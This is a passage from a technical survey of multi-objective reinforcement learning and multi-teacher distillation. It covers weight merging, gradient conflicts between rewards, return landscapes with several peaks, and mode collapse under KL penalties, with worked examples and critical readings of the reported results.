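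GDPO's failure at 1.5B is also atypical. In the original GDPO experiments, a model of the same size and family produced the right format about 81% of the time on another test. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a reward that rarely differs within a group, which is the problem DARA addresses. They say distillation first raises the success rate, and the GDPO loss can then improve the format further.

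### Helpfulness, harmlessness and the direction of KL

Wang and colleagues also trained models to be helpful and harmless, with teacher weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The following scores for the 7B model come from the reward models used in training, so they do not directly measure whether people would prefer the answers.

| Training | Helpful | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness teacher | 5.153 | 5.848 | 5.500 |
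| Harmlessness teacher | 4.865 | 6.179 | 5.522 |
| GDPO | 4.990 | 6.006 | 5.498 |
| Distillation without the GDPO loss | 5.011 | 6.077 | 5.544 |
| SMOPD, forward KL | 5.115 | 6.176 | 5.646 |
| SMOPD, reverse KL | 5.034 | 6.093 | 5.563 |

Picking one of the two teachers at random for each response would give average scores of 5.01 and 6.01. Distillation alone came close to these averages, as expected when the target is an arithmetic mixture. Adding the GDPO loss brought the student close to the helpfulness teacher in helpfulness and to the harmlessness teacher in harmlessness. This is a good compromise, like C with c = 0.8, and neither distillation nor GDPO alone produced it.

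SMOPD requires three training runs, two for the teachers and one for the student, while each baseline used one. Its lead was also smaller or absent on the other models. With Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 5.669, compared with 5.650 for GD²PO, a variant of GDPO that discards responses on which the normalised rewards have opposite signs. With Llama-3.2-3B, GD²PO scored slightly higher, at 5.605 compared with 5.590 for SMOPD.

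The forward KL scored 5.646 and the reverse KL 5.563. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reverse KL lets the student concentrate on some of the teachers' behaviours and lose others. Some of the difference may also come from a noisier training signal in the reverse version, because it used only the token the student had written at each position, while the forward version compared 16. Both versions had the same target, the average of the teachers' probabilities, so the comparison does not test arithmetic against geometric mixtures. Wang and colleagues warn that results from one model do not show that the reverse KL is generally worse.

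They also tried adjusting the teachers' weights during training, based on each teacher's confidence and how poorly the student was doing on that teacher's reward. This did not consistently improve on equal weights.

### Distillation without KL

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues asked whether distillation needs KL. They replaced the log-ratio reward with one that depends only on whether the teacher or the student gives the token a higher probability. The reward is +1 if the teacher does and −1 if the student does.

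This method, BinaryOPD, had a higher average score than the usual reverse KL for four of seven student-teacher pairs and a lower one for three, and the difference was never more than about 1 point. Five of the pairs were for mathematics and two for coding. For example, a 4-billion-parameter student improved from 42.0 to 65.1 in mathematics with BinaryOPD and to 64.1 with reverse KL, while its teacher scored 66.0.

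Lin and colleagues explain the result by pointing out that training keeps returning to similar contexts. If the student is below the teacher's probability, repeated +1 rewards push it up until it passes the teacher, and then the sign reverses. They conclude that distillation needs only the right direction and does not need to match distributions. But averaged over the tokens that the student might write, their update follows the gradient that reduces

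Σ |π_T(y) − π(y)|,

which is twice the total variation distance. BinaryOPD therefore still matches the teacher's distribution, using a different measure of distance. The experiments are good evidence that KL is replaceable, but weaker evidence that matching is unnecessary.

A second experiment tested which tokens matter most. Training only on tokens to which the teacher assigned at least about 2.2 times the probability that the student did, less than 1.5% of all tokens, resulted in an average score of 64.5. Training with +1 on every token, including those to which the teacher assigned a much lower probability than the student did, lowered the score to 40.3, below its level before training. Most tokens, on which the two models nearly agreed, made little difference.

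Lin and colleagues used this finding to let all teachers score every prompt. If all the teachers' scores favour changing a token's probability in the same direction, the reward pushes the student in that direction. If the scores conflict, the reward follows the teacher assigned to the prompt, unless another teacher's score favours the opposite direction strongly (again, by a factor of about 2.2 or more), in which case the reward is 0.

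With one mathematics teacher and one coding teacher, this method averaged 65.4 on six mathematics benchmarks and 58.3 on three coding benchmarks, compared with 64.2 and 55.8 for ordinary routing. When any disagreement blocked an update, more than 90% of tokens eventually received no reward, and the results were about the same as with routing.

The rule protects one teacher's skills while the student learns from another, but it doesn't produce compromises. In the three-response problem with c = 0.8 and the prompt assigned to specialist 1, a student that starts with equal probabilities moves only to about 0.39 for A and 0.31 each for B and C. Specialist 2 blocks any direct reward for A and soon blocks further reductions in B's probability, while C settles at the probability that both specialists give it. The geometric mixture would give C a probability of 0.62.

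### Merging weights

It is also possible to combine specialists without any further training by adding up their parameters. All the specialists must start from the same model, with parameters W₀. If specialist d ends with parameters W_d, its task vector is W_d − W₀, the change that training made. The merged model has parameters

θ = W₀ + Σ α_d (W_d − W₀).

Coefficients that sum to 1 give a weighted average of the specialists, as in rewarded soups, but larger coefficients often work better.

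Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, show what this does to the probabilities when the changes are small. To first order,

log π_θ(y) ≈ log π₀(y) + Σ α_d log( π_d(y)/π₀(y) ),

where y is the next token and π₀ is the starting model. The right-hand side describes the geometric mixture of the specialists, with π₀ making up the difference if the coefficients do not sum to 1. Weight merging is thus a cheap approximation to multiplying the specialists' next-token probabilities, and only one model has to run afterwards.

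### Why merging resembles distillation

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that weight merging also approximates multi-teacher distillation. Suppose domain d has weight p_d in the distillation loss. The KL divergence from specialist d is zero when the student's parameters equal W_d. Its slope is zero there as well, because this is the minimum. The first term that matters is the curvature, which is the Fisher information matrix

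F_d = E[ ∇log π_d(y|x) ∇log π_d(y|x)ᵀ ].

The average is over domain d's prompts and the specialist's own responses. This matrix measures how much the specialist's predictions change when its parameters change. To second order, the distillation loss is therefore

½ Σ p_d (θ − W_d)ᵀ F_d (θ − W_d),

and setting its gradient to zero gives

θ* = (Σ p_d F_d)⁻¹ Σ p_d F_d W_d.

The Fisher merge, which Matena and Raffel proposed in 2022 for other reasons, averages the specialists' parameters but gives each specialist more weight on the parameters that matter most to its predictions. For example, if a parameter affects only mathematics, the merge keeps the mathematics specialist's value.

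The theorem assumes that the specialists share a basin, meaning that one connected region around W₀ contains all of them and the third derivatives of the KL divergences are bounded throughout it. The error then grows at most with the cube of the distance between the merged model and the furthest specialist. The approximation is only useful if the specialists are close together.

A policy with one parameter illustrates this. Let θ be the log-odds of choosing A over B, and let two teachers with equal weight score the same prompt. If they choose A 50% and 80% of the time, exact distillation gives 67% and the Fisher merge gives 63%. If the second teacher instead chooses A 99% of the time, exact distillation gives 91% but the Fisher merge gives only 54%. Small changes in θ hardly affect the choices of a teacher this close to certain, so the merge gives it very little influence.

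For a model with 3 billion parameters, the full Fisher matrix would have about 10¹⁹ entries. Liu and colleagues instead choose only the coefficients α_d, one for each specialist. They estimate how far a merged model would be from each specialist by comparing the log-probabilities of sampled responses, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They pick the coefficients that minimise the largest of these distances.

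In a second stage, the full method trains a separate copy of the merged model in each domain where the remaining error is large relative to the size of that specialist's changes. It then adds part of the resulting change back to the merged model. The table shows results for SmolLM3-3B with specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Instructions | Average |
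|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.49 | 17.05 | 42.52 | 25.35 |
| Equal-weight average | 20.81 | 19.15 | 44.77 | 28.24 |
| Distillation, 600 steps | 24.53 | 21.18 | 47.12 | 30.93 |
| Fisher merge with three coefficients | 24.11 | 23.59 | 47.99 | 31.90 |
| Merge minimising the largest error | 23.86 | 24.09 | 49.60 | 32.52 |
| Full method | 23.93 | 24.63 | 50.52 | 33.03 |
| Separate specialists | 27.24 | 26.27 | 53.52 | 35.68 |

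The merge averaged 32.52 after less than 2 GPU hours of scoring, while distillation reached 30.93 after 600 steps and 144 GPU hours. The merge did better than distillation in coding and instruction following but slightly worse in mathematics. The Fisher merge with three coefficients, the version closest to the theorem, scored 31.90.

The full method's score of 33.03 is a less convincing improvement. The second stage trained only in mathematics, but the mathematics score rose by just 0.07 points, and almost all the gain came from the other two domains. The 33.03 came from adding back one-eighth of the change from the extra training. Adding back a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of it gave averages of 32.01, 32.32, 31.15 and 31.80. This uneven pattern suggests that a half-point difference could be noise.

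The experiment also shows that a small KL divergence does not guarantee good benchmark scores. When Liu and colleagues continued distillation starting from the merged model, coding performance fell even though the student's divergence from the coding teacher stayed below 0.001 per token. They attribute the drop to interference between updates to shared parameters. All five versions of continued distillation they tried scored below the merged model.

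With mathematics and coding specialists based on Qwen3-4B, merging averaged 53.34, compared with 52.46 for standard distillation, 53.79 for a stronger version of it, and 54.14 for the full method. The merging coefficients affected the score much more than the choice of method did. The merge used coefficients of 0.675 and 0.666, while a plain average (0.5 each) scored only 36.75.

Liu and colleagues also tested how far the merged model can move from the starting model before the first-order approximation fails. They used SmolLM3-3B again and gave all three specialists the same coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.75, the approximation explained 93.5% of the variance in the merged model's log-probability ratios. At 1.5, it explained only 55.7%, and the average score fell to 22.48, below the starting model's.

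## Return landscapes with several peaks

Weight merging fails when the merged parameters are too far from the starting model. Ordinary training can also fail, because the return landscape, the function from a policy's parameters to its return, may have several peaks. Gradient ascent climbs whichever peak is uphill from where it starts, and that peak may have a low return.

### Three meanings of "multimodal"

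Researchers use the word "multimodal" for three different things:

- **A return landscape with several peaks.** Each peak is a policy that does better than all policies with slightly different parameters.
- **A target distribution with several peaks.** The distribution that training aims for gives high probability to several distinct behaviours.
- **A spread of returns after one update.** Most of the updates that training might make next leave the return about the same, but some make it collapse.

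One can occur without the others. With c = 0.4, β = 0.25 and equal weights, the Gibbs target in the three-response problem gives A and B the highest probability, 37% each. But the objective, as a function of the three probabilities, has only one peak, at the target.

### Peaks depend on the parameters

Expected return, viewed as a function of the occupancy measure, has no peak lower than its global maximum. A mixture of two valid measures is also valid, and its return is the same mixture of their returns. Mixing a little of the best measure d* into any worse one therefore raises the return, so the worse one cannot be a peak. The same argument works for any concave function of the expected returns under several rewards, such as their minimum.

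However, training changes the network's parameters, and a small step toward d* may require a large change in them or a policy the network cannot represent. The simplest case is a table with one adjustable number for each state and action, which can represent almost any policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that return is generally not concave in these numbers, but gradient ascent can still reach the global optimum under certain conditions.

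*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) proves a related result for tabular policies and for a class of neural networks. If two policies both have a return of at least x, some path through the parameters connects them without the return falling below x. This rules out an isolated inferior peak, because every path from such a peak to a better policy would first have to lower the return. Inferior peaks can appear when the policy is more restricted.

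### Two sources and a Gaussian policy

Suppose an action is a single number a. Source 1 rewards actions near −1 and source 2 rewards actions near +1, each with a bell curve of height 1 and standard deviation 0.3. The policy draws its action from a Gaussian with an adjustable mean μ and a fixed variance s².

As *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) explains, averaging a reward over a Gaussian policy smooths it. Here, each bell curve becomes lower and wider, and its variance rises from 0.09 to v = 0.09 + s². The sum of the two expected rewards is

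J(μ) = (0.3/√v) · [ exp(−(μ + 1)²/(2v)) + exp(−(μ − 1)²/(2v)) ].

The curvature at μ = 0 has the same sign as 1 − v. When v is below 1, the curve bends upward there, so 0 is the bottom of a valley between two peaks. When v is at least 1 (s² is at least 0.91), the only peak is at 0.

| Policy's standard deviation | Peaks at | Summed return at a peak | Summed return at μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.00 and 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
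| 0.5 | −0.99 and 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With a standard deviation of 1, gradient ascent moves the mean to 0 from any starting point. The action 0 earns only 0.004 from each source, and the policy gets most of its return from sampled actions far from its mean. With a narrow policy, the mean moves to +1 if it starts to the right of 0 and to −1 if it starts to the left. The gradient at exactly 0 is zero, but sampling noise would soon push the mean to one side.

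A coin flip between the two narrow policies would earn each source 0.47, and the total would be the same as at either peak, so there is no valley over occupancy measures. A single Gaussian cannot represent the coin flip, so moving its mean from one peak to the other passes through actions that earn little from either source.

According to *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024), theoretical work usually fixes the variance of a Gaussian policy, but in practice gradient ascent adjusts it along with the mean. In this example, if the policy starts with a large variance, its mean moves close to 0 and its variance shrinks to about 0.91. The policy can then improve by narrowing further while its mean moves to one side, but the gradient is tiny at first, so training may seem to have finished long before the mean moves toward −1 or +1.

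Starting with a wide policy is more useful when one peak is better than the other. If the weights are 0.4 for source 1 and 0.6 for source 2, the single peak for a standard deviation of 1 is at 0.68 instead of 0. As the policy narrows, its mean can follow this peak to the better peak near +1.

### Getting stuck with exact gradients

Training can get stuck even when the policy is a full table. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) used a 5 × 5 grid in which going down from the starting corner leads to the best reward and going right leads to a smaller one. They computed every gradient exactly, so there was no sampling noise, but about 25% of random initialisations still ended with the policy that goes to the smaller reward.

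This does not contradict the theorems, because the agent was stuck on an almost flat region and not necessarily on a true peak. For a table, the slope for action a in state s is proportional to

d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a),

where d(s) is how often the policy visits the state and A(s,a) is how much better the action is than the policy's average. Once the agent almost always goes right, π(a|s) is close to zero for going down, and so is d(s) for the states on the way to the better reward. The slope nearly vanishes although a much better policy exists.

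Adding an entropy bonus and gradually removing it reduced the share of runs that ended with the worse policy to zero. The bonus keeps the agent trying both directions until it has learned which is better. On simulated Hopper and Walker robots, Gaussian policies with a standard deviation above 0.1 also learned faster than those at 0.1. Ahmed and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the environment. The example with two sources shows why, since extra randomness can lead the agent to a better peak but can also create a peak that disappears once the randomness is removed.

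### Noisy neighbourhoods

A policy can have a high return and still be close to failure. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied this in simulated robots rewarded mainly for walking or running. They used three standard algorithms, TD3, SAC and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), whose clipping rule GRPO shares. For each algorithm, they saved 10 policies from each of 20 training runs, 600 in total. Starting from each saved policy, they made 1,000 separate one-step updates with different training data and measured the return after each update.

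Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how much their returns varied. For many policies, some updates (up to roughly 10%) more than halved the usual return. The simulator and the policies were deterministic during these tests, so the drops came from tiny changes in the parameters. Successful and failing versions of the same policy moved almost identically until the failing one made a misstep. The Walker robot then fell over, which ended the episode, while the HalfCheetah robot got stuck in a position where it earned almost no reward.

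Rahn and colleagues also tested policies along the straight line between the parameters of two policies. When the two endpoints came from the same training run, the return rarely collapsed, even if they were more than 100,000 updates apart. Between different runs, the line often crossed large regions of very low return. Each run therefore seems to specialise in one kind of behaviour. Zeng and colleagues' theorem could still allow a curved path between runs, and it may not apply to these networks.

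Since stable and unstable policies from one run are connected, training should be able to move from one to the other. Rahn and colleagues tried this by testing each proposed update before accepting it. Their algorithm simulates many possible next updates from the new parameters and averages the worst tenth of the returns. If this average is clearly lower than for the old parameters, the algorithm rejects the update. After 40 updates, this method had reduced the risk of sudden failure more than ordinary training did, but every decision requires running many policies in the simulator.

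Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, look for a method that needs less computation. They train a network to predict the whole distribution of future returns instead of only the average. They reduce the advantage in states where this distribution is lopsided (high skewness) or has many extreme values (high kurtosis). The table shows the standard deviation of returns after one update, averaged over 10 training runs. "Rejection" is the algorithm from Rahn and colleagues.

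| Robot | PPO | Rejection | Predicted distribution, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% for Hopper and Walker2D, with similar returns, but increased it by 56% for HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues argue that the penalty helps when PPO's value predictions don't reflect how much returns vary. The correlation between variation in the value predictions and variation in returns was 0.74 for HalfCheetah and at most 0.50 for the other three robots. This fits their explanation, but four robots are too few to establish it.

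It is also unclear how the penalty works. In the published formula, it depends on the state but not the action, so it lowers the advantage of every action in a state by the same amount. This does not change the average direction of a plain policy gradient. The penalty's effect probably comes from PPO's clipping or from changes in the noise of the updates.

### Conflicting gradients

These instabilities arise even with a single reward. With several, training may also have to choose between updates that increase different sources' returns. Let gᵢ be the gradient of source i's return, the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest. An update Δ changes that return by approximately gᵢ·Δ. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, say that a gradient conflict occurs when gᵢ·Δ is negative for at least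 one source.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients of the returns from sources 1 and 2 are g₁ = (10, 2) and g₂ = (−1, 1). A small step along their sum, (9, 3), lowers source 2's return because g₂ is much smaller than g₁.

One solution is PCGrad, a 2020 method that *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) builds on. If g₁·g₂ is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then adds the results. Here, g₁ becomes (6, 6) and g₂ becomes (−0.23, 1.15), so the update is (5.77, 7.15) and both returns rise.

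Kim and colleagues' method, CoMOGA, instead sets a minimum improvement for each source. This minimum is the amount the source's return could rise if the whole step were used to increase that return alone, multiplied by the source's weight. CoMOGA then finds the smallest update that meets every minimum, and shortens the update if it exceeds the maximum step size. The table compares the three updates for steps of length 1.

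| Update | Change in source 1's return | Change in source 2's return |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients | 10.1 | −0.6 |
| PCGrad | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| CoMOGA, equal weights | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Best possible for that source alone | 10.2 | 1.4 |

CoMOGA gives each source 47% of its best possible improvement. Like MO-MPO, it is unaffected by the scale of a source's rewards.

CoMOGA can also handle safety constraints. It includes them in the same optimization problem, as limits on the update. If the policy already violates a constraint, the updates leave out the rewards until the policy is safe again. This avoids the adjustable multipliers that can make constrained training oscillate.

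Kim and colleagues show how weighted sums can fail, using two functions of two variables. At one starting point, the first function has a much steeper gradient, so optimizing an equally weighted sum mostly follows that gradient and ends in a local optimum. CoMOGA reached the set of Pareto-optimal solutions from all four starting points they tried.

They then trained policies that take the user's weights as input. On simulated two-legged and four-legged robots that had to follow commands while saving energy, CoMOGA satisfied all the constraints and had a larger hypervolume than LP3 and the other alternatives. Its advantage was greatest on the two-legged robot, which falls more easily. Replacing the minimum improvements with a weighted sum reduced the hypervolume, so avoiding conflicts probably contributed to the result. CoMOGA had the largest hypervolume on only three of six standard tasks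 without constraints.

However, avoiding conflict can leave every source with a low return. In the Gaussian example with a narrow policy and a mean between −1 and +1, moving the mean left raises source 1's return and lowers source 2's, while moving it right does the opposite. A method that never lowers either return will therefore leave the mean where it starts. At a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, each source would earn only 0.006. If the method could also adjust the width, it would increase the variance to 0.91, where each source earns 0.18, and stop there. Maximizing the weighted sum would continue to a peak where the total is much higher but one source earns less. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that never lowering any return may confine their policies to a narrow part of the Pareto front.

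Language-model researchers have adopted similar methods. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* compares gradients from chat and mathematics examples. The frequency and strength of conflicts vary greatly between parts of the network, so the method applies PCGrad to each part separately. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trains directly on several sets of human comparisons and adjusts the combined gradient when they conflict. It reports better trade-offs than other methods without reward models on summarisation and safety tasks. It also proves that the method converges to a point where no small update improves every objective, but the stuck Gaussian policy satisfies that condition too.

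### Clipping each reward separately

In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found that gradients for different rewards pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps on robot-control tasks. The conflicts became more common as the policies improved, as expected, because near the Pareto front few policy changes can still improve the return for every source at once.

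Their method, D³PO, applies PPO's clipping rule to each reward's advantage separately and then takes a weighted sum of the results. The usual approach takes the weighted sum of the advantages first and then clips. Under the clipping rule, let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one. If the action's advantage is positive, PPO's objective stops increasing once ρ rises above 1 + ε. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops increasing once ρ falls below 1 − ε.

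While ρ stays between the limits, both orders give the same gradient. They can differ when ρ is above 1 + ε. For example, if both weights are 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −0.9, the weighted sum is +0.05, so ordinary PPO clips it and the gradient is zero. D³PO clips only the positive advantage, and the remaining −0.45 pushes the action's probability back down.

Ambadkar and colleagues say this keeps a learning signal that ordinary PPO discards. But the action is slightly good under the chosen weights, so the signal isn't evidence that the policy should avoid it. Once ρ is back inside the limits, the gradient is positive again. In this example, D³PO therefore makes PPO's limit firmer for actions on which the rewards disagree, and its benefit may come from steadier updates.

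D³PO trains one policy that takes the weights ω as input. To stop the policy from ignoring them, it adds the penalty

( KL( π(·|s,ω) ‖ π(·|s,ω′) ) − α‖ω − ω′‖₁ )²,

where ω′ is a slightly different set of weights. The penalty asks for behaviour to change in proportion to the weights. This can be the wrong goal, since the best policy for a weighted sum often stays the same over a wide range of weights. Ambadkar and colleagues expect the rewards to outweigh the penalty in such cases.

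When every method had the same amount of experience, D³PO had the largest hypervolume on all six continuous-control tasks. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 13% on Hopper with two objectives to more than threefold on Ant with three. A shorter experiment tested D³PO's components separately. The table gives hypervolume in units of 100,000.

| Robot, two objectives | Weights before clipping | The same, with each advantage normalised separately | D³PO | D³PO without the diversity penalty |
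|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 | 2.32 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.86 |

Ambadkar and colleagues write that separate clipping brought a much larger gain than separate normalisation, particularly on Humanoid. Their results support this for Ant, but on Humanoid normalisation added slightly more than clipping (1.17 against 1.09). Without the diversity penalty, the Humanoid policy behaved in much the same way for all weights.

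### Grouping the objectives

When there are many objectives, a designer can train several policies and let each one handle objectives that go well together. The difficulty is finding good groups, because ten objectives already have 1,023 possible non-empty subsets and testing each one would require a full training run. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, estimate the results instead:

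1. Train one policy on all the objectives. For a sample of its actions, record the advantage and the gradient of the action's log-probability.
2. Choose random subsets of the objectives. For each subset, estimate how further training would change the parameters.
3. Score each pair of objectives by the average estimated performance of the subsets that contain both.
4. Divide the objectives into groups with high scores between their members.

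The second step is fast because it treats log-probabilities as linear in the parameters. The algorithm looks for a parameter change that makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, giving more weight to larger advantages. This search is a logistic regression, and compressing each gradient to 400 numbers makes it small enough to solve quickly. The linear approximation had an error of about 2% or less when the parameters moved by up to 1%, and up to 10% when they moved by about 5%.

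The main test used ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One policy for all tasks | 71.3% |
| CARE, the best single-policy alternative | 84.0% |
| Three random groups | 58.2% |
| Three groups based on gradient similarity | 69.6% |
| Three groups based on estimated performance | 94.0% |

Random groups did worse than a single policy, so having three policies cannot by itself explain the improvement. The result for gradient similarity also suggests that agreement between two tasks' gradients at one moment poorly predicts whether the tasks will help each other over a whole training run. Estimating the groups took up to 26 times less computation than finding them through full training.

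In tests on three simpler control problems, the groups were used to choose representative tasks for training a policy that then had to adapt to new tasks. The method scored higher than the alternatives on all three problems, but on LunarLander it beat gradient similarity by only 2 points (82.8 against 80.8), and both scores had a standard deviation of 6.9.

Grouping works for the robot arm because the arm performs one task at a time and can use the policy for that task's group. In the Gaussian example, grouping would produce one policy near −1 and another near +1, which does not help if both sources have to share a single policy.

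## Collapse onto one kind of answer

A language model can represent almost any set of probabilities over answers, so it can keep two separate behaviours, which a single Gaussian policy cannot. Even so, reinforcement learning often produces a model that gives only one kind of answer to a question with many good ones. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is a peak of the policy's probability distribution. With several reward or preference sources, the policy may give only the answer that one source scores highest.

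### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

The usual explanation for this collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse KL penalizes a policy only slightly for ignoring one of the target's peaks, so textbooks call it mode-seeking. They call the forward KL mode-covering because it penalizes the same omission heavily.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) studies imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. In its example, the expert is a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A Gaussian policy with a fixed variance, trained with the forward KL, averages the two and drives into the obstacle.

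A smaller example has three actions. The expert chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner must pick one of three policies: always a, always b, or a mixed policy that mostly chooses c. The table shows both divergences when the mixed policy chooses a and b 10% of the time each.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | infinite | 0.69 |
| Always b | infinite | 0.69 |
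| Mixed | 1.61 | infinite |

Minimizing the forward KL gives the mixed policy, which 80% of the time takes an action the expert never takes, while minimizing the reverse KL gives "always a" or "always b". Ke and colleagues argue that copying one of the expert's behaviours is often enough, and safer than interpolating between them. Their larger tests, on simulated robots, used experts with only one behaviour, so the evidence for this argument comes from the small problems.

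This result depends on restricting which policies the learner can choose. If it could also choose a and b half the time each, both divergences would be zero for that policy, so minimizing either would produce it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in a simulation. A Gaussian fitted to a target with two peaks behaves as the textbooks describe, but a policy with a separate probability for each action recovers both peaks with either divergence. Language models are closer to the more flexible policy. The direction of the KL may still matter when training stops early or the model cannot match the target exactly, which may explain why SMOPD did slightly better with the forward KL.

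### A target that is already concentrated

GX-Chen and colleagues ask what the policy would look like if training succeeded completely. With a reverse-KL penalty, it would be the Gibbs target. Dividing the target's probabilities for two answers cancels the normalising constant and leaves

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β ).

Suppose the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. If the first answer's reward is higher by 0.01, the resulting policy gives it about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as often as the second. In the three-response problem with c = 0.4, weights of 0.505 and 0.495 are enough to create this gap between A and B, so a designer who considers the sources almost equally important would get a policy that practically always gives A.

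When two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so their probabilities keep the ratio they had under the reference policy. This is usual in mathematics training, where every correct answer earns 1. If the reference policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, the optimal policy still gives the first 15 times as often as the second. Lowering β removes the wrong answers but does not change this ratio.

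If the better answer is rarer under the reference, β determines which answer the policy gives more often. In one of the paper's examples, the rewards are 0.75 and 1, and the reference gives the worse answer about 6.7 times as often. The two answers are equally likely under the policy at β = 0.132. The better answer is 1.8 times as likely as the worse one at β = 0.1, and about 10 billion times as likely at β = 0.01. Both answers are common only within a narrow range of β.

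Like a reverse-KL penalty, a forward-KL penalty does not guarantee diverse answers, but it concentrates the policy much less on the higher-reward ones. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it leads to a different target from the reverse-KL penalty, and that its gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target. Two answers with the same reward still keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards differ by 0.01, and β = 0.001, the better answer becomes about 20 times as likely as the other under a forward-KL penalty, compared with 22,000 times under a reverse one.

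*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the policy cannot collapse to "a deterministic or low-support distribution". It reasons that if the reference policy has full support, meaning that it gives every answer a non-zero probability, then so does the Gibbs target. The mathematics is correct, but a non-zero probability can be too small to matter. With β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.1, the worse answer appears about once for every 10⁴³ appearances of the better one, so in practice it will never appear during training or use.

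### Collapse from expected return alone

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse does not require a KL penalty. They consider a policy that chooses directly between outcomes, such as final answers, using a table with one adjustable number zᵢ per outcome. The probability pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ). Following the exact gradient of the expected return changes zᵢ at the rate pᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is the advantage, so

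d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

If two outcomes are equally good, the more common one gets the larger update. It then becomes more common still, which increases its next update.

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. Solving the equations shows that the ratio between the two correct answers rises from 4:1 at the start to about 30:1 when the error rate has fallen to 1%, and about 93:1 at 0.1%. The policy approaches complete collapse onto the more common correct answer, although every mixture of the two has the same expected return.

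This explains how training can lose diversity that the objective does not penalise. But Sinha and colleagues overstate the result when they call collapse inevitable under any optimisation algorithm. The extra factor pᵢ comes from applying the ordinary gradient to the numbers zᵢ. The natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much the probabilities change, gives a rate of aᵢ − aⱼ, so two equally good answers keep the same probability ratio. If all the outcomes earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and even the ordinary gradient changes nothing. A KL penalty also gives the objective a single optimum, where equally good answers have the same probability ratio as in the reference policy.

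### Inverse probability scaling

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is to divide each outcome's reward by its probability. In their version of GRPO, called IPS-GRPO, the scaled reward is

r(o) / max( p̂(o), ε ),

where p̂(o) is the share of the group that reached outcome o, and ε prevents very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. If six of eight responses give answer A, two give answer B, and both answers earn 1, the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4. Ordinary GRPO would give all eight responses an advantage of zero. With scaling, B's advantage is positive and A's is negative, so the policy moves toward B.

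With exact probabilities, training converges to a policy that gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. This prevents collapse, but it doesn't maximise the return. In the three-response problem with c = 0.8 and equal weights, the average rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so C gets a probability of only 44%. The policy's average reward is 0.63, compared with 0.8 for always choosing C. The probabilities also depend on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward lowers C's probability to 37.5%, which is a problem for Bradley–Terry rewards because their zero point is arbitrary.

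Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of questions with a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that appeared in samples from the trained model. FlowRL is an earlier method that trains the model to match a distribution based on the rewards.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
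| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

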